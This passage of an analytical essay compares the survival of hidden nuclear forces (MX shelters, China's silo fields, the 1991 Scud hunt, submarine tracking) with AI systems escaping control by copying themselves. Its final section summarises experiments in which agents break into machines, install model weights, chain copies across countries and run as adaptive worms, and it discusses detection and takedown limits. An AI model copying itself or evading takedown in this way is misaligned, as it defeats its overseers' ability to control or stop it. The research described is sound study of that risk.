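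The cost contest also depended on a treaty limit on Soviet warheads. Without one, the Soviet Union could have answered new shelters with new warheads, perhaps quite cheaply if it put them on large missiles it already had. The United States never ratified SALT II, which included such limits. The shelters might still have been worth building, but their value would have depended on whether the United States could keep adding shelters as the Soviet Union added warheads.

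President Ronald Reagan's administration wanted the missile but had doubts about the shelters. In March 1981 his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, appointed a panel to review the options. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, covered subjects including anti-submarine warfare and the effect of large construction projects on arid land. It identified five feasible ways to base the missile, including building the shelters, defending the bases with short-range interceptors, and launching the missiles while an attack was under way.

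Reagan abandoned the shelter plan on 2 October 1981. Zwart (2012) attributes the MX's troubles to many causes, including rivalry between the military services, competition for money, changing nuclear strategy, relations with the Soviet Union, and a struggle between Reagan and opponents in Congress. Most of these have little to do with whether the shelters would have protected the missiles. The programme was eventually cut to 50 missiles in existing silos, whose vulnerability had prompted the search for another way to base them. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft recommended adding a small mobile missile, nicknamed Midgetman, to compensate for that vulnerability.

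Nobody ever found out whether the United States could have kept the locations secret for decades. The arithmetic shows only that cheap hiding places protect very well as long as the enemy cannot tell them apart.

### Lieber and Press on accuracy and sensors

Missiles kept getting more accurate after the MX dispute. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is undermining the methods states have used to protect their nuclear forces. They group these methods into hardening, concealment and redundancy (a large and varied arsenal).

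The article's main evidence on hardening is a comparison of American submarine-launched warheads. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the article's Belfer Center summary, gives such a warhead about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. The summary attributes the increase to better missile guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's position at launch. Submarine missiles, once useful mainly against cities and other soft targets, could by then threaten silos too.

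Ignoring warheads that fail, the formula implies that a rise in kill probability from 9% to 90% required the ratio of lethal radius to CEP to grow about fivefold. To achieve the same rise through explosive power alone, an attacker would have needed a bomb about 120 times as strong.

Lieber and Press write that plausible strikes could eliminate even a large arsenal, and give 200 hardened silos as an example. Their two probabilities imply the following results for such a force, if every warhead succeeds or fails independently and none interferes with another:

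| Warheads per silo | Average silos left, 1985 | Average silos left, 2017 | Chance that none is left, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 20 | Almost zero |
| 2 | 166 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 151 | 0.2 | 82% |

In 1985, an attacker would have needed 49 of these warheads per silo for a 99% chance of destroying it, compared with two in 2017.

When several warheads are fired at one silo, the explosion of one can destroy or deflect the next. Planners call this fratricide, and it used to be a serious obstacle to such attacks. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, a review of Lieber and Press's article, explains why they think accuracy has removed the problem. In their analysis, about a quarter of the warheads on American land-based missiles in 1985, and nearly all those on submarine missiles, would have exploded too far from a silo to destroy it, and these near misses could also have spoiled the next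 shot. Lieber and Press conclude that modern warheads would not miss. A warhead might still fail in flight, but it would then usually not explode over the silo and endanger the one behind it. The attacker can therefore add more warheads to compensate for unreliable ones.

Greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads. A small warhead that explodes close enough to a silo can destroy it while still being too high to throw up much radioactive dust, so a strike on a missile field might kill far fewer civilians. In a second article, Lieber and Press say some such strikes would produce virtually no fallout. They think this weakens an old reason for restraint, the assumption that any nuclear attack meant mass slaughter. Some silos may even be vulnerable to conventional weapons.

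Mobile missiles and submarines are fairly easy to destroy once found, and Lieber and Press argue that advances in sensors and computing increasingly favour the side searching for them. Better radar satellites, drones and unattended ground sensors pick up a wider range of signals and can watch for longer. Computers can also process the data and pass it to commanders much faster than they could during the 1991 Gulf War, when American-led forces struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press acknowledge that finding mobile forces is still a major challenge.

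Redundancy has declined because the United States and Russia have far smaller arsenals than in the Cold War, which leaves an attacker fewer targets. Lieber and Press conclude that further reductions could be dangerous, especially as conventional weapons, missile defences and cyber operations improve. They recommend that the United States strengthen its ability to attack enemy nuclear forces, though they accept that this could provoke arms races.

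Ludvik finds most of this persuasive but thinks Lieber and Press may exaggerate the vulnerability of forces that hide. Because information about modern submarines is secret, they have to rely on evidence from the Cold War, which can show how vulnerable Soviet submarines were but not how vulnerable today's are. Their detailed analysis of mobile missiles covers North Korea's road network, and they concede in a footnote that the results do not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

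Ludvik also asks whether a government that could disarm a rival would do so. Small nuclear powers' ability to retaliate after a first strike has always been doubtful, and stronger enemies have considered attacking them, but no such crisis has ended in a disarming strike. Ludvik attributes this mainly to conventional deterrence, but also to alliances, norms and geography. He expects that great powers can keep their forces survivable if they are willing to pay, and that smaller ones may not be able to.

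The argument about silos mostly holds despite these objections. Its weakest point is probably the assumption that warheads fail independently. If there were a 5% chance of a common fault, such as a guidance error that affected every missile of one type, the chance of destroying all 200 silos could not exceed 95%, however many warheads the attacker used. A leader might well hesitate at a 5% chance of facing most of an enemy's arsenal. Still, thick concrete protects silos the enemy can locate much less than it did in 1985.

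### China's silo fields

China has nonetheless been building hundreds of silos. In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found three new fields in the north and west of the country. Geekweek Interia's *Prawie 3000 km² i setki silosów*, a Polish report from 2026, puts about 120 silos near Yumen, 110 near Hami and 90 near Yulin. The three fields together cover nearly 3,000 square kilometres, and the silos are usually a few kilometres apart, far enough that an attacker would have to aim at each one separately.

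The latest official American account of the silo fields is the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, dated 23 December 2025. It was the first in the series to identify the fields' locations and layout, according to The Washington Times (2025). Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the Pentagon now thought China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos with DF-31 class missiles, up from "at least some" the year before. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists, which monitors the fields by satellite, had not found enough evidence to confirm the new estimate. He suggests that the Pentagon may be relying on human sources or intercepted communications.

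If about 100 of the 320 silos are full and an attacker cannot tell which, the fields work like a modest version of the MX plan, with roughly three silos for each missile. Using Lieber and Press's figure of 90%, two warheads for every silo would leave about one loaded missile on average. That attack would take 640 warheads, about a sixth of the 3,700 that the Federation of American Scientists estimates are in the US stockpile. An attacker who knew which silos were full would need only 200. China may intend to fill them all, in which case the protection would come from the number of missiles rather than from hiding which silos hold them.

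The missiles also need warheads. The Pentagon estimated that China's stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and was on track to pass 1,000 by 2030. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) still estimated about 600 warheads in July 2026, with more in production.

For years the Chinese government avoided discussing the silos. In 2026, a state television documentary showed a military engineer, Cui Daohu, describing his work on "houses for missiles" in the desert. Mondo's *Kina konačno priznala!* reports that Robert Rust, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reads the programme as a message about second strike. He thinks China fears that American missile defences could stop the missiles that survived a first attack, so it wants more to survive. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, similarly disputes the common American view that China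 is racing for parity, arguing from Chinese sources that the size of China's nuclear force has long followed its leaders' judgments about who their main adversary is.

China may plan to launch its missiles before incoming warheads explode, rather than rely on the silos to survive an attack. The Pentagon says China is developing this capability, called an early warning counterstrike. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Such a missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so China could have time to fire. A silo used this way only has to keep a missile ready to launch, so the attacker's accuracy matters much less. The silo's lid must still open, and the Pentagon reports that corruption in military procurement contributed to faulty lids.

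*China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) describes satellite images of a sprawling network of new military sites near China's silo fields. If mobile missiles can use the launch pads, an attacker would have to find those missiles as well as destroy the silos.

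## The historical record: finding mobile missiles and submarines

A mobile missile launcher is a heavy truck with little protection, and a nuclear explosion several kilometres away can wreck it. It survives by moving, so a photograph shows only where it was at that moment, whereas a silo is still where it was photographed a year ago.

Suppose a satellite detects a launcher, which then drives at 60 km/h for 30 minutes, about the time an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. The launcher could then be anywhere within 30 km, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers within 5 km, it covers about 79 square kilometres, and the attacker needs at least 36 warheads to be sure of hitting this one launcher. The real number is higher because the circles must overlap to leave no gaps, which adds about a fifth even in the most efficient pattern.

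The minimum number of warheads per launcher is (vt/r)², where v is the launcher's speed, t is the time since anyone last saw it, and r is the warhead's lethal radius. Because the time is squared, doubling the delay quadruples the number of warheads the attacker needs. Four warheads are enough after ten minutes, but 144 are needed after an hour. With a half-hour delay, 100 launchers far apart would require 3,600 warheads, nearly the whole American stockpile.

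Roads make the search easier. A launcher confined to a single road with no turnings must be somewhere along a 60 km stretch after half an hour, and six warheads can cover that stretch. The calculation also assumes that the attacker saw the launcher at the start of that half hour.

### The Scud hunt of 1991

The best-documented search for mobile missiles took place in 1991, when an American-led coalition fought to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq fired modified Scuds, which were Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The missiles were so inaccurate that the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, called them "militarily insignificant", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. But the attacks might have drawn Israel into the war and split the coalition, so coalition aircraft searched for the launchers.

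The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) describes how badly planners misjudged the problem. They expected Iraq to fire mainly from known fixed sites. They also thought that mobile crews would need hours to set up and would reveal themselves in the process, and that decoys would cause little trouble. Iraq never fired from the fixed sites, which drew bombs away from the mobile launchers. Much of the mobile force had probably left its main bases by the end of August 1990, more than four months before the bombing began. American analysts noticed vehicles disappearing from the bases but could not find where they had gone.

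| The Scud hunt | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Strikes on all missile targets, including factories and fixed sites | 1,460 |
| Strikes reported against mobile launchers | 215 |
| Scud patrols that bombed something else | 1,000 |
| Mobile launchers that aircrews claimed to have destroyed | 80 |
| Mobile launchers that special forces claimed to have destroyed | 9 to 11 |
| Confirmed kills by aircraft | 0 |

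The strikes and the diverted patrols together account for most of the often-quoted 2,500 Scud sorties. Aircrews claimed to have destroyed more than twice as many launchers as Iraq probably had. American intelligence estimated before the war that there were about 35, and Iraq later admitted to 19. United Nations inspectors destroyed ten of those and confirmed that the Iraqis had destroyed the other nine. The survey accepts that the coalition may have destroyed a handful of launchers, but it found no indisputable proof that aircraft operating on their own destroyed even one.

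Over 80% of the launches took place at night, and Iraqi crews could drive away within minutes of firing. In trials before the war, a Scud launcher had proved "virtually impossible to find" at night, even when American aircrews had its coordinates. Pilots on patrol saw 42 launches during the war but located the target well enough to drop bombs in only eight cases, according to an extract from the survey's summary on Frontline's *weapons* page.

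Decoys and ordinary lorries account for many of the mistaken claims. Even on the ground, United Nations inspectors could not tell the best decoys from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards. At a press conference on 30 January 1991, American officers showed a video of an air attack and said it had hit at least three launchers, but the vehicles were probably fuel trucks.

The hunt may still have reduced Iraq's rate of fire, which fell from an average of 4.7 missiles a day in the first week to 1.5 a day over the rest of the war. The survey considers this explanation plausible. However, launches increased again towards the end, and a crew that spends more time hiding will fire less often even if nobody destroys its launcher.

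Iraq's nuclear programme was also hard to find, although its buildings could not move. On the eve of war, the planners' target list contained only two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found 21. During the war, the Iraqis moved nuclear fuel and important machinery into nearby fields, so some accurate bombs hit nearly empty buildings. By mid-1992, inspectors had found and destroyed more of Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes than the bombing had destroyed.

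### Why nuclear missiles may be easier to find

The political scientists Long and Green (2014) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the Scud hunt does not prove mobile missiles are safe, though many strategists have treated it as proof. The United States had barely studied how Iraq deployed its Scuds, whereas it could spend years watching a nuclear rival's missiles in peacetime. It also had less reason to take risks, because the Scuds carried conventional warheads and could not reach American territory. Israelis complained during the war that the patrols were not aggressive enough. A Scud is also much smaller than an intercontinental missile such as the Soviet SS-25, which weighed over 100 tons and needed suitable roads.

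Long and Green also point out that a nuclear attacker does not need to know the target's location so precisely. In 1991, pilots who were told that a Scud had just been launched from within a particular square mile generally still could not find the launcher. A warhead with a lethal radius of 5 km would easily cover that square mile, and a launcher driving at 60 km/h would need about five minutes to get clear. But the flash of a launch is visible only once the missile is gone, and someone attempting a disarming first strike would have to find the launcher before then.

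Their last argument concerns communications. Iraqi commanders appear to have controlled the Scuds entirely by landline and courier, which left American listeners with very little to intercept. Long and Green doubt that a nuclear power would do the same, because orders would arrive slowly and an attack could cut the lines. Leaders could get around this by letting missile crews decide when to fire, but most leaders would be afraid to.

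This argument is less convincing than the others. A government that seriously feared a first strike might accept slow communications, since it could still retaliate hours later. Long and Green reply that the delay would give the attacker more time to search, and that communications in calmer times would already have revealed much about where the missiles go. The second point is probably true of a force that practises in the same places it would use in war. The Scud hunt is good evidence that aircraft struggle to find a disciplined force the attacker has not studied, but much weaker evidence that a nuclear force could stay hidden from an attacker that had spent years preparing to find it.

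### Tracking Soviet submarines

Long and Green's evidence that the United States could find mobile missiles and submarines comes from declassified documents, earlier histories and the recollections of officials. It is strongest for submarines. To come within range of the United States, early Soviet missile submarines had to sail from their northern bases through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, so the Americans knew where to listen for them.

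The physics of the ocean also helped the US Navy find Soviet submarines. Sound travels quickly near the surface, more slowly in the colder water below, and then faster again as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend back towards the depth where they travel slowest, so they can stay in that layer for hundreds of miles with little loss of clarity. The Navy placed underwater microphones to pick them up. It could not pinpoint a submarine this way, but it could direct aircraft and quiet American submarines to roughly the right area. An American submarine might then follow a Soviet one for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were trailing.

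In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced submarines with longer-range missiles, which could threaten the United States from waters close to the Soviet Union. Sound did not travel as far in these shallow waters, and the Soviet navy could protect the submarines there. American submarines could still wait near the ports and follow Soviet submarines out. The U.S. Navy also built ships that towed long lines of sensitive microphones, and it reportedly tapped Soviet military cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, which carried details of patrol schedules and maintenance problems.

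Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the Navy could identify individual Soviet submarines by hull number and count them in port or at sea. He "felt very comfortable" about the Navy's ability to attack the Soviet missile submarines at short notice. His account is good evidence of what a senior commander believed, but nobody tested that belief in war. Most of what American electronic eavesdropping contributed remains classified.

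### Tracking Soviet missiles on land

The evidence for mobile missiles is patchier. When the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25 mobile missile in 1985, President Reagan's administration ordered an urgent programme for attacking mobile targets. According to a declassified history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the aim was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the Soviet force. Meeting that goal could still have left a quarter of the missiles available for retaliation.

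An SS-25 launcher travelled in a convoy with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, guards, and a truck carrying supplies and a field kitchen. If the guards radioed that the road ahead was clear, or the tanker's crew arranged a meeting, listeners could learn where the launcher was going. Satellites alone could probably locate a transmitter only to within an area several kilometres across, but the content of a message could be more useful. A crew might report that it had reached a coded location, and analysts who had watched earlier exercises might know which clearing the code referred to.

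It is unclear how often this worked. Censors removed all the text from the two pages of the NSA history that cover the agency's work against mobile missiles. A Russian officer wrote that the Americans had found the rail-based SS-24 missiles in the 1980s by intercepting their radio signals, but he cited the Western press, so his account may not be independent evidence. The historian Matthew Aid also says the NSA intercepted the communications of the SS-24 and of a shorter-range mobile missile. These sources don't show how many launchers the Americans could have located on a given day.

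Even an accurate location would soon have been out of date. In 1988 an Air Force analysis found that improved procedures could give ten missiles new targets in just under 12 minutes. Adding 12 minutes to the half-hour flight in the earlier example raises the minimum from 36 warheads per launcher to 71. The United States also spent heavily on a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but the Cold War ended before it entered service, and officials cancelled it.

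Long and Green claim that American intelligence was much better than most outside experts believed, but they take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any particular time. Their claim seems right for submarines. For land-based missiles, the public record shows an expensive effort and probably some success.

American trackers could narrow their search by watching the ports that submarines left and the straits they passed through, and by learning which Soviet roads could carry a 100-ton vehicle. A hidden force needs contact with the outside world to get orders, fuel and repairs, just as a hidden AI copy does to get hardware and electricity. Reducing this contact, as Iraq did, makes a force slower and harder to command.

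### Iran's launchers in 2025 and 2026

Recent wars have provided new evidence, though much of it comes from governments with reasons to exaggerate. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran after years of preparation that included smuggling in attack drones. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents this campaign as a closer parallel to an attack on nuclear forces than the Scud hunt was. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. Iran's first two retaliatory waves contained 150 missiles, while later waves contained only tens. The smaller waves suggest that the attacks had an effect, but they do not confirm Israel's count of destroyed launchers.

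CSIS also points to Ukraine's Operation Spider Web, in which agents hid small drones in cargo trucks and used them to attack Russian bombers on the ground. Bombers are almost impossible to attack in the air over Russia, but they have to land. The operation took 18 months to plan and hit about 40 aircraft.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. Vilches Arguello (2026), in *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*, reported an Israeli claim that less than two weeks of fighting had destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's launchers. Two days later, Bloomberg reported in The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) that a week of intensive strikes had barely changed the number of launchers remaining. The U.S. Air Force survey found a similar pattern in 1991, when bombing tended to succeed quickly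 or not at all.

American intelligence was less optimistic than the Israeli military. By early April, after strikes on more than 12,300 targets, it estimated that Iran still had nearly half its launchers (Rediff, *US intel report counters Trump on Iran's missile capability*, 2026). In May, Ynet relayed a New York Times report that a new American assessment estimated Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers. Iran had also regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

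Iran probably did not double its number of launchers in two months. The estimates come from different agencies and may count different things. KQ2, an American television station, reported that Iran had moved launchers into bunkers and caves, and that the attackers bombed the tunnel entrances and the bulldozers Iran used to reopen them. A launcher behind a blocked entrance might look lost in March and be back in use by May. Ynet also reported that American officials did not know how many of the destroyed launchers were decoys.

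The attackers had much better sensors than the coalition had in 1991, and they had reportedly destroyed 80% of Iran's air defences. They still could not count the launchers reliably, let alone eliminate them. However, their difficulties came more from digging and deception than from the launchers' movement, so they are weaker evidence about missiles that stay on the move throughout a war.

### Satellites, AI and countermeasures

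Lieber and Press's argument that sensors increasingly favour the hunter predates the latest AI systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and warns that AI-based intelligence may make mobile missiles and nuclear submarines much easier to find. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to disarm its rivals. This is a forecast about systems that nobody has built, and Pimpale's longer companion essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, bases it mainly on AI speeding up military research and making large constellations of surveillance satellites cheap.

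More satellites would shorten the time between sightings, but not the warheads' flight time. Even if a satellite watched a launcher continuously, the launcher could drive 30 km during a half-hour flight. The attacker would need warheads that could change course in flight, or weapons already close by. If the flight took 15 minutes, the minimum in the earlier example would fall from 36 warheads to nine.

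CSIS has estimated how vulnerable China's mobile missiles are to an American first strike, using a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020. In peacetime, most of the missiles sit in known garrisons, and very few would survive. On high alert, China would disperse them, but if American surveillance keeps improving, an attack in the 2030s might still leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads, even after a considerable expansion of China's force. These results depend on assumed chances of detection that outsiders cannot check. CSIS does not think the United States could safely exploit this advantage, partly because it would also need to keep enough warheads to deter Russia.

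AI programs can examine far more images than human analysts can, but false alarms are a serious problem when the target is rare. In a country with 100 launchers and 100,000 lorries of similar size, a program that recognises 99% of the launchers and mistakes only 1% of the lorries for launchers will produce a list of 99 launchers and 1,000 lorries. Looking again will remove many of the lorries if the mistakes are random, but it will not help much against a good decoy, which the program may mistake for a launcher every time.

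In 2017 RAND brought AI researchers and nuclear experts together to discuss whether AI could track an enemy's launchers. Geist and Lohn (2018) report in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that one group, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent specialist in generating realistic fake images, replied that most machine-learning systems are inherently open to manipulation and that states would learn to fool them. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so their disagreement is weak evidence of what AI can do now. Participants in a later workshop suggested attacking the sensors and communications links instead of the AI, which could work no matter how good the AI was.

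The same technology can also help the side that hides. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) expect it to offer new ways to deceive an enemy, sturdier communications and better warning of an attack. American forces have begun to worry about being found themselves. In *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, Wermeling (2026) argues that disrupting Chinese surveillance may be crucial to the survival of the mobile launchers that the US Army and Marine Corps are deploying in the region.

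Quiet submarines still seem harder to find than truck-mounted missiles. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI accepts that advanced AI may improve sensors dramatically, but points out that physics limits how much usable engine noise travels through churning seawater; software cannot recover a signal that never reaches the microphone. Chinese missile submarines benefit less from this limit because, according to CSIS, they are far noisier than American or Russian ones.

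A tracking system could cause trouble before it worked well. Geist and Lohn warn that a rival only has to believe the system works, and that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. A government that thought its launchers were about to become visible might scatter them early in a crisis or prepare to fire them sooner, without knowing how much the other side could see.

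## Controlled experiments: AI systems copying themselves to other machines

An AI system would escape attack by having working copies elsewhere, rather than by driving away as a missile launcher does. Researchers have been testing whether models can make those copies themselves. To do so, an agent must gain control of a second machine, copy the model's weights and harness onto it, start the model there, and check that it answers. The new copy must then be able to do the same, or the system will gain only one extra location.

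Researchers usually do at least one hard part for the agent, such as giving it access to the second machine or making that machine easy to break into, so a success rate means little unless readers know what help the agent had.

### Copying without breaking in

In 2025 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems it tested had completed a replication task. As Air, Volkov and colleagues point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the group gave the agents direct access to the copy's destination, so they did not have to break into anything. With this access, one model with 32 billion weights succeeded 70% of the time.

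*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an essay about an earlier paper by the same group, objects that the researchers ran few trials and that the task was "rather trivial". The task took roughly 30 steps, mostly writing code and typing commands, which models already did well. The essay still accepts that the agents copied themselves onto another file system. But if an agent can copy itself only where its owner lets it, the owner can delete the copies as easily as the original.

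The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead tested the steps of self-replication separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that covers obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there for a long time. The best models in 2025 did well at obtaining computing power, which involves tasks such as navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to install copies and to keep their access to a machine. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

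The most successful model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The score was the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds only 7% of the time on each attempt would score above 50%. An agent working alone must also complete every stage in a row. If there were five stages and it completed each one 80% of the time, it would complete all five in only about a third of its attempts. AISI warned that success on every component would not guarantee full replication.

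### Palisade's break-in tests

Air and colleagues at the American organisation Palisade Research combined the stages in May 2026. They set up pairs of simulated machines, one running the agent and the other running a web application with a single deliberate flaw. They prompted the agent to break into the second machine and install a complete copy of a model there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered a request.

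The test conditions made the agents' task much easier. The prompt named the target, the flaw was easy to exploit, and the target machine had nothing in place to detect or block an intruder. It also had the powerful AI chips the copy would need.

| Agent | Model it installed | Working copies | Success rate | Success rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
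| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took less than a year. Each model had 36 runs, so the percentages are uncertain (the true rate for Opus 4.6 could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%), but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

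Opus 4 got full control of the target machine in all 36 of its runs, but it moved the weights in only eight of them and got the model to respond in two. Opus 4.6 moved the weights in 35 runs and got a response in 29. The older model could already break in every time, so the improvement was in transferring 119 gigabytes and getting an unfamiliar installation working. That is ordinary technical work, much like what companies pay coding agents to do, so models will probably keep getting better at it whether or not anyone trains them to replicate.

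None of the closed models copied itself. Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers, and the agents had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen, a family of models with openly published weights. Air and colleagues use these runs to estimate what open models will be able to do once they catch up with closed ones. That seems a fair forecast, but the runs don't show whether Claude could steal its own weights from Anthropic. A closed model's company could also stop the agent at any point during the break-in by cutting off its access to the model.

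The open Qwen models did copy themselves. The largest one refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so its success rate is much lower when refusals count as failures. The rate that excludes refusals better indicates what someone who wanted to release a self-copying agent could achieve, because refusals were inconsistent and anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse.

To keep spreading, a copy must also be able to copy itself. In a follow-up test, copies of the largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of attacks on a second target, and the copies made in that round succeeded in 6% of attacks on further targets. If each copy got only one try, the original copying and both later rounds would all succeed about once in a thousand attempts, but an agent that could keep trying would succeed far more often.

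One demonstration used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The smaller Qwen model started on the Canadian machine with one prompt, broke into the American machine and installed a copy of itself there. The copies then continued to Finland and India. Each target machine had a different flaw, and the researchers had given each machine the address of the next one in advance. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. A single completed chain shows that this kind of spread is possible. If each step had the 33% success rate from the single-machine test, all three steps would succeed about once in 27 tries.

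In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from one machine to the next. In a few, it noticed that the same file was available on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there, although nobody had suggested this. Agents that rely on downloads all depend on the company hosting the file, but only until they have it. Taking the page down would therefore stop some new copies but leave the existing ones running.

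### The 13,000 simulated copies

Palisade also published a simulator that applies the measured times and success rates to a world with an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies within twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. Each replication took between 30 and 60 minutes. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, the population grows by a factor of 1.81 each round, and one copy becomes about 13,000 after 16 rounds.

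But this assumes that each copy is as capable as Opus 4.6. In the experiment the copies were Qwen models, which succeeded at most 19% of the time on the same target. If Opus keeps working and its Qwen copies spread at their own lower rate, the same calculation gives about 65 copies after twelve hours. Finding targets would slow the spread further. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable chips, are reachable from the internet, and have flaws that these models can exploit. Few servers on the open internet have such chips. The 13,000 is best read as an upper limit that assumes a ready supply of vulnerable servers with suitable chips.

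Outside experts made similar points about the whole study. In an interview with The Guardian, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the cybersecurity specialist O'Reilly said that malware has copied itself between machines for decades and that the researchers had planted the flaws. But he thought this was probably the first time an AI model had exploited flaws to copy itself to a new server. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts added that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. One of them, Watkins, thought anything as large as Mythos, a leading Anthropic model, could not feasibly replicate this way. He was more worried about human attackers using AI than about AI systems roaming the internet by themselves.

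The objection about traffic is strong for an ordinary office, where nobody has a reason to move a file that large, but weaker for the places that could run the copy. Air and colleagues note that companies with many AI chips transfer models all the time, and that the agents in their experiments used several transfer methods, so there was no single pattern to look for. They also cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder, but that figure covers attacks of all kinds, many of them much harder to notice than a 119-gigabyte transfer.

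### A worm that borrows its model

A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Toronto, reported a longer test on a larger network in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm (malware that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine) around an open-weight model that fits on a single AI chip. They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 simulated computers, including servers, office machines and small connected devices, and let it run without intervening for seven days each time.

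On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and installed a working copy on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent was seven generations. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had active defences. The researchers acknowledge that this is artificial, because a real network would mix weak machines with well-protected ones. They also chose not to add features for hiding or resisting removal, so a criminal's version might be more effective.

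Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so defenders could stop them by repairing the flaws those attacks used. This worm worked out an approach for each machine. In three cases it read published warnings and used them to exploit flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. It therefore lacks one weakness of older worms, whose copies all depended on the same flaws. If defenders repair any one flaw, the worm still has others to try.

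The worm depended instead on infected machines with AI chips. Most of its copies were only the agent software, without the model. A copy on a machine with no AI chip had to send its questions to an infected machine that had one, and if that machine went down, the copy switched to another. Guan and colleagues write that the worm has no single point of failure and that disabling any subset of infected machines would not neutralise it. The second claim cannot be literally true, because disabling every machine with an AI chip would leave the remaining copies with no model to query. Twenty infected machines that all rely on three others are roughly as hard to stop as those three, which defenders could find by following the traffic.

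The worm was resilient partly because several copies could keep attacking a difficult machine until one got in, even though individual attempts often failed. The copies shared any passwords they found, and each new copy received a list of the machines still to attack. This shared information provides part of the backup of notes and credentials that an AI system would need to carry on after losing a machine. The team has withheld parts of the design so that criminals cannot reuse them, which is sensible but means that few outsiders can check the results.

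### Television boxes and the price of dispersal

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published a study by William Zhou and Daniel Freeman about whether models could spread across cheap household devices without using a data centre. These devices are very common and their owners rarely check them, whereas machines with powerful AI chips are relatively scarce and mostly belong to organisations that monitor them.

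The researchers tested the parts separately. In one test, a small model had to get inference running on unfamiliar hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that a Qwen model with 9 billion weights succeeded on eight of nine hardware types, from small hobbyist boards to large server chips. When the model could pass notes to its successors, its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study. The weights stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from the notes.

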